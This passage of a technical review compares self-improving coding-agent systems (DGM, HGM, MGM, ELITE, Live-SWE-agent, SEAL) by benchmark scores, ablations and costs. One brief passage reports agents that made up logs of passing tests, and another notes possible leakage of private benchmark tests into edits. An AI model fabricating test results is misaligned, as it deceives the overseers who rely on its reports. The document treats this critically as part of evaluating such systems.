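On SWE-bench, o1's prompt contains the agent's code, the log of the failed attempt, the original issue, the agent's patch, and the benchmark's private tests with their results. The agent cannot see these tests when it solves a task, but information from them could reach it through o1's proposal. o1 is instructed to propose an improvement that is not specific to one issue or repository. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and code changes and found no sign of solutions written for particular tests.

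The prompt also includes advice for o1 to keep tools general and not to force the agent through a fixed sequence of them. It includes a request to describe the proposal as a GitHub issue, detailed enough for a software engineer to implement.

Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, analysed DGM's public logs and found that, on SWE-bench, DGM sometimes based an edit on a goal its designers had written in advance instead of on a failed task. These goals included reducing the number of empty patches and coping with a full context window. Edits with these goals changed the score by 0.34 points on average, compared with 0.33 for edits that began with o1's diagnosis of a failure.

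The particular failure in the log probably had little influence on the edit. If it had much influence, a child should solve the task from the log more often than the parent's other failed tasks. Across 145 edits, the children solved the task from the log 8.3% of the time and the other failed tasks 11.6% of the time. The difference could be chance, but the test would probably have detected an advantage of ten percentage points for the task from the log. In one case, three different failures from two repositories led to the same proposal, to let the editor change a range of lines.

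The proposals may still have been useful. A better editor can help with many tasks without favouring the one that prompted it, and o1's instructions asked for general changes. But a prompt that asked only for a useful general change might do as well as one that includes a long failure log, and it would take less compute to try. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) criticizes basing each edit on one agent's attempt at one task, and instead compares evidence from several tasks and lines of descent.

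Rong He also ran an experiment in which the failure clearly did influence the edit. A small open model, Qwen3-4B, revised its own instructions after reading a question it had got wrong, together with the right answer. With the revised instructions, it answered that question correctly 52% of the time and other questions it had previously got wrong 27% of the time. But its overall score fell by 19 points, largely because it had often rewritten the line that controlled the length and format of its answers. In a later experiment that prevented the model from editing this line, the losses were much smaller. The experiments differed in other ways too, but protecting the output format instructions from edits is an easy precaution.

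### What DGM tests and what it cannot edit

Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 60 SWE-bench tasks costs about $350, so DGM tests its agents in stages. Every child first attempts ten tasks, which show whether it can still edit code. A child that passes attempts 50 more. If it then solves over 40% and ranks among the two best agents in the archive, it attempts another 140. This spends most of the money on agents that might be good, but DGM ends up comparing scores from different numbers of tasks. The first 60 tasks all come from two Python projects, Django and Sphinx, so DGM judges most agents on those two projects alone.

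On Polyglot, an agent that solves over 40% of the first ten tasks moves on to 50 more. These runs use o3-mini and cost about $5 for all 60 tasks.

The benchmark results matter because an agent's own account of its edit may be false. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an article by Sakana AI, which took part in the research, describes agents that made up logs of passing tests.

DGM cannot change the weights, the archive, the rule for choosing parents, the benchmark or the diagnosis step. *Hyperagents* points out that DGM's designers made the diagnosis step specifically for coding benchmarks, which limits DGM's ability to improve itself in other fields. Zhang and colleagues see no fundamental reason why the agent could not diagnose its own failures. They used o1 for diagnosis because it reasoned better than the other models available at the time.

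### What the 80 rounds produced

Zhang and colleagues ran DGM for 80 rounds each on SWE-bench and Polyglot. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the code edits in both cases. It also attempted the SWE-bench tasks, while o3-mini attempted the Polyglot tasks.

DGM raised the score on SWE-bench from 20.0% to 50.0%. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search, it raised the score from 14.0% to 38.0%, but on the full Polyglot benchmark the same agent's score rose only from 14.2% to 30.7%. The lower figure is the better estimate, because DGM had picked the agent for doing well on those 50 tasks. Three Polyglot runs averaged 40.7% on the smaller set, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the method seems reasonably repeatable on Polyglot. Zhang and colleagues report no repeat runs on SWE-bench, where one run takes about two weeks and costs roughly $22,000.

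The best agents had a more precise editor, which could show selected lines and replace one piece of text without rewriting the whole file. They could also attempt a task several times, use what they learned from earlier attempts, and ask a model to choose the best patch. Extra attempts cost money, so part of the gain comes from spending more on each task. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that better agents generally cost more to run, although some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones.

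The scores show how much a scaffold could add to models from late 2024 and early 2025, but they are no longer near the frontier. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites a later result of 78.3% on a 60-task subset of SWE-bench Verified and 93.3% on Polyglot, both with the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The newer model may account for much of that difference, so the figures do not show that the later method is better at improving scaffolds.

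### Removing parts of DGM

Zhang and colleagues also ran DGM with parts of it changed or removed:

| System | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the best agent as the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive; always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The system without an archive hardly improved on SWE-bench and ended where it began on Polyglot. But it is a weak baseline because it also lacks any selection by score. Each working child replaces its parent, even if the child is much worse. A simple loop that undoes harmful edits would be a fairer baseline.

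Always picking the best agent is closer to such a loop. SICA also chooses a parent this way, though this experiment used DGM's agent. This method scored about ten points lower than the full system on SWE-bench and eight points lower on Polyglot, which is the best evidence in the table that returning to weaker versions can help. However, differences of this size need to be confirmed with repeated runs, because one lucky early edit can affect all later versions.

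In the fixed-improver control, the starting agent makes every edit. This control gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for DGM, so most of DGM's gain did not require a better editor.

The systems also had unequal budgets, though each ran for the same number of rounds. The SWE-bench run of the full system cost about $22,000, while the runs without an archive and with a fixed improver cost about $10,000 each. Some of this difference may result from DGM's success, because better agents get more tests and often cost more to run. Still, someone with $22,000 could run either of the cheaper systems twice and keep the better result.

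### Whether the edits transfer

An edit might help only because it suits a quirk of the model in use during the search. Zhang and colleagues therefore put other models into the starting scaffold and into the best scaffold that DGM had found:

| Benchmark | Model | Starting scaffold | Best DGM scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
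| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The SWE-bench scaffold transferred well, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved even more with it than the model DGM had used. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score of 19.0% with the starting scaffold suggests that scaffold severely limited its performance, so the improvement would probably have been smaller with a better starting point.

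The gain of just over one point on Polyglot is about three tasks out of 225, which chance could easily produce, so it is weak evidence for Zhang and colleagues' claim that the results show the same generality. DGM found that scaffold while testing with o3-mini, which scored 14.2% in the starting scaffold, compared with 32.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The changes may have made up for weaknesses that the Claude models did not have.

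Transfer between benchmarks was uneven too. The agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the starting score and close to the 30.7% scored by the agent DGM developed on Polyglot itself. The agent from the Polyglot run scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, only 4.5 points above the starting score. Polyglot's single-file tasks may do less to improve an agent's ability to search and edit a large project.

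In another run, DGM used only Python tasks from Polyglot. The resulting agent also did much better than the starting agent in other languages, though somewhat worse than an agent from a run that used all the languages. These results support trying a scaffold found elsewhere before paying for a new search, but it may not help. The two Polyglot rows in the table show almost no benefit from a scaffold that had doubled another model's score.

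### Does better coding mean better self-editing?

The claim that the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) improves itself depends on agents that score higher on benchmarks also being better at editing their own code. Zhang and colleagues assume this, while Sakana AI presents it as a finding. Benchmark scores alone can't establish it.

The assumption is most plausible for the work DGM gives its agent. First, o1 chooses a change and describes it in an issue. The parent then implements that change in a Python repository, which is close to a SWE-bench task. But choosing what to change is the harder decision, and nothing in DGM makes o1 better at it. SICA's agent has to choose its own changes, a skill that benchmark tasks barely test, so the assumption is weaker there.

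Rong He used the DGM logs to check whether better parents made better edits. A parent that scored well through luck will probably have a child that seems worse, so Rong He measured the parent's quality on half of the tasks and the effect of the edit on the other half. On SWE-bench, a parent that scored ten points higher made edits that were about 1.5 points worse, with a 95% interval from 3.5 points worse to 0.2 points better. The logs therefore provide no evidence that the edits improved as the agents did.

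This does not refute the assumption either. A strong agent has already solved the easier tasks, so even a better editor may find it harder to raise the score further. DGM's main run did not have several editors modify the same agent, so its results cannot separate the editor's skill from the difficulty of the remaining tasks.

Better agents did seem more likely to produce working descendants. When agents edited themselves on SWE-bench, the share of attempts that produced a working agent rose from 43% in the first half of the run to 55% in the second. When the starting agent made every edit, the share fell from 42% to 23%. Perhaps the starting agent, which had to overwrite whole files, had more trouble changing the code as the descendants grew more complicated, whereas a self-editing agent would have had the newer tools. This supports a weak form of the assumption, that later agents are less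 likely to break their own code, but an edit can leave an agent working without improving it.

Most edits had little net effect. A typical DGM edit fixed about seven of 58 tasks and broke about six others. The average edit raised the score by 1.1 points, with a standard deviation of 7.2 points. Because the effects varied so widely, a system that tried many edits and built on the good ones could make progress even if the average effect were zero.

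Rong He simulated how much DGM would progress if its edits helped and harmed equally on average. The simulation followed DGM's rules for choosing parents. It used DGM's logs to estimate how much the effects of edits varied, how noisy the tests were and how often an edit produced a working agent. The median best score across simulated runs was 51%, compared with a best score of 50% in the actual run. In 90% of the simulations, the best score was between 37% and 65%.

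The close match is not independent confirmation, because the estimates came from the same runs that the simulation was meant to reproduce. Some agents may still have become better editors. But the match does show that DGM's score could have risen without any improvement in the average edit, and that selection could have produced most of the gain. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* likewise reports a mismatch between an agent's benchmark score and its potential for further self-improvement, and instead judges an agent by its descendants' scores.

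## Deciding which versions to build on and when to rewrite

A search that favours agents with high benchmark scores may keep choosing the wrong agents to build on, a problem that *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (HGM) tries to solve. Anyone running a self-improvement loop also has to decide what the improver should read before each edit, and whether to run a long search or let the agent adapt during each task.

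### Judging a parent by its descendants

In biology, a clade is an ancestor together with all its descendants, and HGM's developers use the word in the same way for agents. An agent's clade metaproductivity (CMP) is the score that the best agent in its clade can be expected to have when the search ends:

$$\text{CMP}(a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a' \in C(a)} U(a')\right]$$

Here $C(a)$ is the clade of agent $a$ at the end of the search, and $U$ is the share of tasks an agent solves. Nobody can know this value while the search is still running. HGM estimates it by pooling all the test results in the clade so far:

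$$\widehat{\text{CMP}}(a) = \frac{\text{tests passed in the clade}}{\text{tests run in the clade}}$$

Suppose a search has produced two agents, A and B, with two children each. The scores are invented.

| Agent | Own result | Children's results | Whole clade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 of 20 (70%) | 8 of 20 and 8 of 20 | 30 of 60 (50%) |
| B | 10 of 20 (50%) | 13 of 20 and 13 of 20 | 36 of 60 (60%) |

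SICA's rule would choose A, the best version so far. But each of A's two edits lost 30 points, while each of B's two gained 15. If that pattern continues, A's next child will score about 40% and B's about 65%, so B is the better parent.

HGM does not simply take the agent with the highest estimate. It uses Thompson sampling, which draws a random pass rate for each agent from the range that fits its results, and then picks the agent with the highest draw. With $s$ passes and $f$ failures in the clade, the draw comes from

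$$\text{Beta}\big(\tau(1+s),\ \tau(1+f)\big)$$

An agent with few results has a wide distribution, so it sometimes gets the highest draw and is selected again. The parameter $\tau$ is the starting budget divided by the remaining budget. As it grows, the draws vary less, and HGM selects the agents with the best estimates more often.

If A and B were the only candidates, HGM would choose B about 86% of the time at the start of the search and about 98% of the time after three-quarters of the budget had been used. Thompson sampling on the agents' own scores would choose A about 90% of the time at the start. In a real search, the four children would also be candidates, and B's children would often be chosen.

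The estimate is an average, whereas CMP depends on the best descendant. An agent with one excellent descendant and many poor ones would have a high CMP but a low estimate. HGM reduces this problem by running more tests on agents that do well, which gives good descendants more weight in the pool.

HGM also separates testing from editing. At each step, it either creates a new agent or runs one existing agent on one task, whereas DGM tests each new child on at least ten tasks straight away, even if the child fails the first nine. HGM creates an agent whenever the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. This rule allows about 16 agents after 100 tests and about 55 after 800. At the end, HGM picks the agent with the highest pessimistic estimate of its success rate, so an agent that passed two tests out of two does not beat one that passed 40 out of 60.

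When tests run in parallel, easy tasks tend to finish first, so a new agent initially looks better than it is. In the HGM experiments, many agents passed their first ten tests, and then their scores dropped quickly. The bias had almost gone after 50 tests.

The HGM paper also proves that exact knowledge of CMP would be enough to implement a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that tests are repeatable, that every edit uses the same amount of the budget and that proofs use none of it. HGM has only a rough estimate of CMP, so the Gödel machine's guarantee doesn't apply to it.

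### What HGM gained over DGM and SICA

HGM's developers checked how well each system's measure correlated with the score of an agent's best descendant. To avoid circularity, they removed the branch containing that descendant from HGM's estimate. On SWE-bench, the correlation was 0.78 for HGM, 0.44 for SICA and 0.29 for DGM when agents with more tests were given more weight. Without the weighting, HGM's advantage was small, at 0.51 compared with 0.44 for SICA and 0.41 for DGM.

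Each correlation comes from a different system's search tree. SICA and DGM use the same measure in this test, the agent's own score, so the difference between 0.44 and 0.29 comes entirely from the trees and the tests. These could also explain part of HGM's advantage on SWE-bench. HGM's advantage was clearer on Polyglot, with or without the weighting.

In the main comparison, all three systems started from the same agent and were limited to 800 tests. On SWE-bench, GPT-5 wrote the edits and the cheaper GPT-5 mini attempted the tasks. On Polyglot, one size of Qwen3-Coder wrote the edits and another attempted the tasks.

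| System | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | Did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| DGM | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The comparison is fair in that the systems had the same starting agent, models and number of tests, except that SICA broke down on SWE-bench after 360 tests because its prompts outgrew the context window. But HGM beat DGM by only two tasks on SWE-bench, which could easily be due to chance. The saving in computing time is more convincing, as DGM took 2.4 times as long as HGM on SWE-bench and 6.9 times as long on Polyglot. Some of that saving probably comes from HGM's parallel scheduling, which starts a new job as soon as a processor is free. The experiments cost about $5,000 in total.

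Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, later ran both systems three times with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench. HGM averaged 88.3% and DGM 86.7%, a difference of one task. HGM took 15.7 hours and DGM 43.2. This fits the earlier result that HGM reaches about the same score as DGM in much less time, though several of HGM's developers took part in this study too.

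HGM also ran a longer search with GPT-5 mini, using 8,000 tests on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. On SWE-bench Lite, excluding the 93 tasks that also appear in Verified, the resulting scaffold solved 40.1% of tasks with GPT-5 mini, compared with 34.8% for the starting scaffold and 39.6% for SWE-agent, which people designed. The gain over the starting scaffold is reasonable evidence that the edits also help on new tasks, but the lead over SWE-agent is about one task.

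With GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini, the same scaffold solved 48.8%. HGM's developers call this human-level agent design because the best verified entry on the leaderboard, SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, solved 48.3%. The two entries use different models, so comparing their scores is weak evidence about the scaffolds. There is also no result for the starting scaffold with GPT-5. The scaffold clearly works with the larger model, but some or all of the rise from 40.1% to 48.8% may come from the model.

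### What the improver reads

HGM changes how a search picks parents, but each edit still starts from the record of one failure, as in DGM. Meta-Harness, by contrast, has no rule for choosing parents, and its improver can look through the files from every earlier version. In its most demanding experiment, the improver opened a median of 82 files per round and consulted more than 20 earlier versions. It often built on a strong version.

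Lee and colleagues give an example from Terminal-Bench. Two early versions each combined a repair to the scaffold's structure with a rewritten prompt, and both did worse than before. The improver had to compare both failures to find that they shared the prompt change. It then separated that change from the structural repairs, and later moved to a safer change that only added to the existing scaffold. This produced the best version of the run.

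In the text-classification experiment, access to execution records raised the best score as well as the median. The best scaffold reached 56.7% with the full records, 41.3% with only code and scores, and 38.7% with code, scores, and summaries.

Lee and colleagues also compared Meta-Harness with other search methods, giving each the same improver model and the same number of scaffold tests. OpenEvolve, which uses scores to guide how it evolves programs, found a scaffold that reached 43.3%. Sampling many independent rewrites of the starting scaffold did slightly better, at 44.2%. This suggests a more elaborate search adds little when the improver has little information to work from.

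The comparison is fair for someone whose main expense is running tests. It isn't matched on reading. Lee and colleagues estimate that one test of a scaffold can generate up to 10 million tokens of records in their largest setting, while the other methods they reviewed produced at most 26,000 in theirs. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.)

All of those scores come from the tasks used in the search. On held-out tasks, the chosen scaffold reached 48.6%, compared with 40.9% for ACE, the best scaffold designed by hand, and used less than a quarter as much added context. On nine other datasets, its lead shrank to 2.9 points. In a mathematics experiment, a scaffold that looks up solved problems raised five models' average score by 4.7 points over no lookup, but only 1.3 points over ordinary keyword search.

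The Terminal-Bench result is weaker because the search and the final test used the same 89 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 74.7% with the better of the two starting scaffolds and 76.4% with the scaffold Meta-Harness produced, a gain of between one and two tasks. Lee and colleagues argue that the benchmark is too small to split into search and test sets, and they checked the scaffold for text copied from particular tasks. That check can't detect general strategies that happen to suit those 89 tasks.

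### Comparing related versions

Giving the improver everything is expensive, and a weaker model may struggle to use it all. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (MGM) keeps HGM's method of choosing parents and gives the editing agent two records to compare. In one kind of edit, the agent reads its own attempts at two tasks and looks for a weakness that affects both. In another, it reads its failed attempt next to an attempt at the same task by an agent from another line of descent. When no suitable pair exists, MGM uses an ordinary edit based on a single failure. The records come from tests the search has already run, so the comparisons need no extra tests.

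The argument for comparison is that it narrows the list of suspects. If an edit picks one suspect part of the scaffold at random, and repairs a broken part with probability $s$, the chance of a useful repair is

$$p = s \times \frac{\text{broken parts among the suspects}}{\text{all suspects}}$$

If a failed task relies on six parts of the scaffold and one is broken, an edit that targets one of the six at random has a one-in-six chance of picking the broken one. Comparing that task with another failed task that relies on only two of those parts, including the broken one, raises the chance to one in two. But if the tasks failed for different reasons, the broken part may not be among the shared ones, and the comparison misleads. MGM's proof assumes that the comparison is sound, and its simulation sets the size of the benefit in advance, so neither shows that real agents benefit.

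The experiments are better evidence. MGM and HGM both used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, started from the same agent, ran 200 tests, created 24 new agents and took similar amounts of time.

| Test | Starting agent | HGM | MGM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot, 60 tasks | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| Polyglot scaffold on SWE-bench Pro | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
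| Polyglot scaffold on SWE-bench Multilingual | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |

The five-point lead on SWE-bench Verified is a difference of three tasks. The Polyglot lead is much larger, and the last two rows suggest that it didn't come only from fitting the Polyglot tasks. The SWE-bench Verified scaffolds also worked with other models. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the starting scaffold scored 45.0%, HGM's scored 70.0% and MGM's scored 75.0%.

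When MGM's developers removed the comparisons between lines of descent, its Polyglot score fell to 74.6%. HGM scored 77.9%, even though it could not compare an agent's attempts at different tasks and this version of MGM still could. Either comparing attempts across tasks does little on its own, or results vary by several points from run to run. MGM's developers acknowledge that their budget allowed few repeat runs. MGM also tests agents more often on tasks that some agent has already failed, which may account for part of its lead.

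### Evolving agents without a benchmark

Running tests is the main expense in most of these searches. Ren and colleagues removed benchmark tasks from the loop altogether in a system called ELITE, short for Explore-then-Integrate. A round works like this:

1. The agent reads its own source code and a short history of earlier edits, and lists seven weaknesses with a proposed repair for each.
2. It implements each repair in a separate copy of the same parent.
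3. Automatic checks reject copies that don't compile, lack a required interface or change files they should leave alone.
4. The model reads the surviving copies, decides which changes work together and which conflict or overlap, and writes one new version that combines the compatible ones.
5. Stricter checks try out the new version's tool calls and main loop. If it fails, the parent stays.

The system therefore replaces the score with the model's reading of the code, which it uses to choose what to keep, and fixed checks that test whether the result can run. Neither measures whether the new agent solves more tasks.

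In one round, one copy could now report a command's exit code, which shows whether the command failed, but it timed out on very long output. Another copy could return 100,000 lines of output but didn't report the exit code. The combined version did both. A search that kept only one of the two copies would have lost a useful change.

Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with DGM and HGM, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash for both editing and tasks. The scores are averages of three runs.

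| System | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | – | – |
| DGM | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 43.2 | $45 |
| HGM | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 15.7 | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 4.9 | $8 |

DGM and HGM used the same 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks to choose their agents, so their Pro scores are probably too high. The subsets of Verified and Polyglot are a fairer test, because no system used them in its search. ELITE gained 9.3 points on Verified and 5.3 on Polyglot, while DGM and HGM hardly changed on either. Results with Qwen-3.7-Plus were broadly similar, although HGM also gained on Polyglot, and DGM and HGM had only one run each.

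The starting agent may have made the problem easier than it looks. In one ELITE run, Ren and colleagues later tested all seven copies from the first successful round. Six scored between 77% and 83%, so almost any of the first edits would have produced most of the run's final gain. The combined version scored 81.7%. The next four accepted updates added only five points in total, including two drops. A separate run started from mini-SWE-agent, a better-established scaffold, and used Claude Opus 5.5. Its score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 71.7% to 83.3%, so ELITE can also improve an agent with fewer obvious faults.

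Without the checks, the average score on SWE-bench Pro was 59.4%, no better than the starting agent's. But in the run that Ren and colleagues examined closely, six of the seven rejections in step 3 were false alarms.

Scores still help when the aim is to do well on one benchmark. In another single run, Ren and colleagues tested each of the seven copies on 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks and kept the best instead of combining them. This run reached 91.7% on SWE-bench Pro but did worse than ELITE on the other two benchmarks. A sensible compromise would be to run ELITE without scores and then test the few versions it accepted, since the last one may not be the best.

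### Rewriting during the task

All the systems so far rewrite themselves in advance and then use a fixed scaffold. In *LIVE-SWE-AGENT*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) let the agent extend its scaffold while it works on a bug. They started from mini-SWE-agent, which has about 100 lines of code and gives the agent only a command line. They changed the prompt to tell the agent that it may write scripts to use as tools, and added a short reminder after every step to consider whether a new or changed tool would help. The main loop never changes, and the agent discards its tools at the end of each task.

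Some of the tools that Live-SWE-agent writes are general. For example, it often writes an editor that reports when the text to be replaced isn't in the file. The usual replacement command gives no warning, so an agent can believe it has fixed a bug when it has changed nothing. Other tools suit one project, such as a script that displays library catalogue records in a readable form. An agent would have trouble planning such a tool before looking at the project.

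On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, Live-SWE-agent did better than mini-SWE-agent with each of four models:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Live-SWE-agent | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 59.8% | 63.0% | $0.04 to $0.05 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 68.4% | $0.28 to $0.27 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 70.6% | 75.4% | $0.56 to $0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 77.4% | $0.46 to $0.48 |

This is a good comparison because the model and the rest of the scaffold are the same and the costs are close. Four gains of three to five points are also unlikely to be luck. The gain can look larger on small samples. On 50 of these tasks, Claude 4.5 Sonnet went from 62% to 76%. The instructions on making tools added only two of those points, and the reminder after each step added the other twelve.

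Xia and colleagues also report that Live-SWE-agent scored 65.0% on the 60-task subset that HGM's developers had used, compared with HGM's 56.7%. The comparison is unfair because they reused the published figures for the older systems, whose searches had started from an agent that scored only 40%. Live-SWE-agent started from a much better scaffold, so its lead may have little to do with when the rewriting happened.

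The full benchmark gives a closer comparison, since HGM's long search also used GPT-5 mini. After 8,000 tests, HGM's agent solved 61.4% of the tasks. Live-SWE-agent solved 63.0% with no search, and plain mini-SWE-agent solved 59.8%. The runs had different time limits, and HGM had chosen its agent using the same tasks. Even so, mini-SWE-agent, a publicly available 100-line scaffold, matched most of HGM's improvement over its starting agent.

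Building tools during the task depends on a capable model. GPT-5 Nano's score fell from 44% to 14% on the 50-task sample because it didn't understand what the tools were for and often got stuck in a loop. A weak model may do better with a scaffold from an earlier search, since a stronger model can write the tools in advance.

The number of tasks matters too. A search is paid for once, while Live-SWE-agent writes its tools again for every task, which adds about $0.12 per task with Claude 4.5 Sonnet. If it brought the same benefit, a $30 search would pay for itself after 250 tasks, and a $5,000 search after about 42,000. Xia and colleagues suggest saving useful tools for later tasks, which would spread the cost of writing them over more tasks.

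## Changing the scaffold or changing the weights

When the model is the problem, as GPT-5 Nano was in Live-SWE-agent, a loop that can edit only the scaffold can do little to fix it. The alternative is to train the model, and several systems from 2026 combine training with scaffold edits.

### What each kind of edit reaches

At each step of a task, the scaffold sends the model some text $c$, and the model returns a reply $y$. The weights $\theta$ determine how likely each possible reply is:

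$$y \sim p_\theta(y \mid c)$$

A scaffold edit changes which texts the model receives, how often it is called and what happens to its replies. If the new scaffold sends the same text as the old one, the probability of each reply stays the same. A weight update changes $p_\theta$ itself, so it can alter the reply to any text, including texts unrelated to the training data.

If an agent often finishes without running the tests, a scaffold edit could add a reminder to the system prompt or reject any attempt to finish before a test run. The alternative is fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, in this case transcripts in which the agent ran the tests. The model would then tend to run them under any scaffold without a reminder, but fine-tuning alone wouldn't guarantee it.

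### SEAL: a model that writes its own training data

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, built a system called SEAL in which a model writes the data for its own weight updates. In their main experiment, the model has to learn the facts in a short passage well enough to answer questions later without seeing it. One round works like this:

1. The model reads a passage and lists several implications of it. This list is called a self-edit.
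2. The system fine-tunes a copy of the model on the passage and the list.
3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The system repeats steps 1 to 3 with several different lists and finds the one whose copy improved most.
5. It fine-tunes the original model to write lists like the winning one, and discards the copies.

Suppose a passage says that a bridge opened in 1932 and put the local ferry out of business. A useful list might add that people crossed by ferry in 1920 and that the ferry was gone by 1940. A copy trained on those sentences is more likely to correctly answer "How did people cross the river in 1920?" than one trained only on the original passage.

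The outer loop looks for weights that make helpful self-edits likely:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(C,Q)}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{e \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid C)}\big[r(e, Q, \theta)\big]\Big]$$

Here $C$ is a passage, $Q$ is its set of questions and $e$ is a self-edit. The reward $r$ is 1 for a successful self-edit and 0 otherwise. It depends on $\theta$ because a self-edit that helps one version of the model may not help a later one. SEAL therefore has to test new self-edits in every round instead of reusing old results.

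Zweiger and colleagues found two standard reinforcement learning algorithms unstable for this purpose and settled on a simpler one. With $N$ passages and $M$ self-edits for each, it changes the weights in the direction

$$\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M} r_{ij}\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(e_{ij} \mid C_i)$$

Every self-edit with a reward of 0 drops out of the sum. What remains is ordinary fine-tuning on the successes.

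### What SEAL gained and what it forgot

The researchers ran two rounds with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using 50 passages per round and five self-edits per passage. They then tested the result in two ways, with a separate update for each passage and with a single update on 200 passages.

| Training data | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
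| Passage and self-edits, before the outer loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and lists by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and self-edits, after the outer loop | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone taught the model almost nothing, so nearly all of the gain came from the restatements. The outer loop, which taught the model to write better lists, raised the score by 7.3 points over the initial self-edits with one passage at a time, but by only 2.8 points with 200 passages together. In the 200-passage case, the initial self-edits already provided most of the benefit. The lead over GPT-4.1's lists in the first column is too small to mean much.

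In a second experiment, the self-edit was a set of training instructions. The tasks were puzzles from ARC, in which a solver infers a rule from a few example grids. The one-billion-parameter model chose how to rotate, flip or resize the examples to make more training data, and set the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. After the outer loop, 72.5% of its self-edits led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before.

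Those percentages are 29 and 8 successes out of 40, from five self-edits on each of eight test puzzles. Zweiger and colleagues chose puzzles that the model could solve with a good training set-up, and it solved all of them with one set-up designed by people. SEAL may therefore have learned little more than one good set-up.

The more serious problem is forgetting. In another test, the researchers kept the updated weights after each passage and went on to the next. The model's scores on earlier passages gradually fell as the updates accumulated, though they didn't collapse. The reward doesn't penalize forgetting, and the researchers suggest adding a penalty for it.

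SEAL also needs a set of questions for every passage, and training and testing each self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds. At that rate, the 250 self-edits in a round would take two to three hours if run one after another.

*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up to SEAL, points out that a self-edit stores the facts of one passage, and that SEAL's test doesn't measure whether the self-edit made the model better at learning. The outer loop does train the model to write self-edits, a skill that later updates depend on. But the loop itself runs on a fixed algorithm that people wrote.

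### Comparing the two routes

| | Scaffold edit | Weight update |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per trial | Writing the edit, then testing | Collecting data, training, then testing |
| Speed | Often minutes, before testing | Under a minute for SEAL's tiny updates, far longer for thousands of agent transcripts |
| Undoing it | Restore the old file | Restore the old weights; removing one update from the middle of a series is hard |
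| Reading it | As an ordinary code change | The training data is readable, but its effect on the weights is not |
| Use with other models | Possible, with uneven results | The weights fit one model, but another can train on the same data |
| Risk to old skills | Can break tasks that used to work, but leaves the model intact | Can damage skills anywhere in the model |

In their survey, Ren and colleagues describe weight updates as slower but more stable and scaffold updates as faster and easier to reverse. Training adds to the cost of weight updates, but the difference can be small because both kinds of update need the same tests, and testing is often the largest expense. Many people use a commercial model over the internet and usually can't change its weights, so they have to change the scaffold.

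Scaffold edits can also do a lot of harm, as when the small model in Rong He's experiment rewrote its own instructions. But a test on the same tasks was enough to reveal the damage, and restoring the old instructions could undo it. When a model's weights are changed, it may forget skills that nobody thinks to test.

A weight update can also make a model dependent on one scaffold. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a study in which models fine-tuned on transcripts from one scaffold lost up to 29 points under another. Models without that fine-tuning varied much less.

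### The ceiling argument

For any given weights, there is a best possible scaffold, and its score is a ceiling for scaffold search:

$$J^*(\theta) = \max_{\Sigma} J(\theta, \Sigma)$$

As before, $J$ is the average score of an agent with weights $\theta$ and scaffold $\Sigma$. A scaffold search can approach $J^*(\theta)$, the upper limit of $J$ over all scaffolds with $\theta$ fixed, but cannot exceed it. Only a change to $\theta$ can raise that limit. This is true by definition, so the disagreement is about how high the limit is.

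The argument that scaffold changes have limited potential is that more steps, tools and memory only help a model use abilities it already has. If a model misunderstands a bug every time, reading more files and trying again will mostly produce more wrong patches. SICA's small gains on reasoning tests fit this view.

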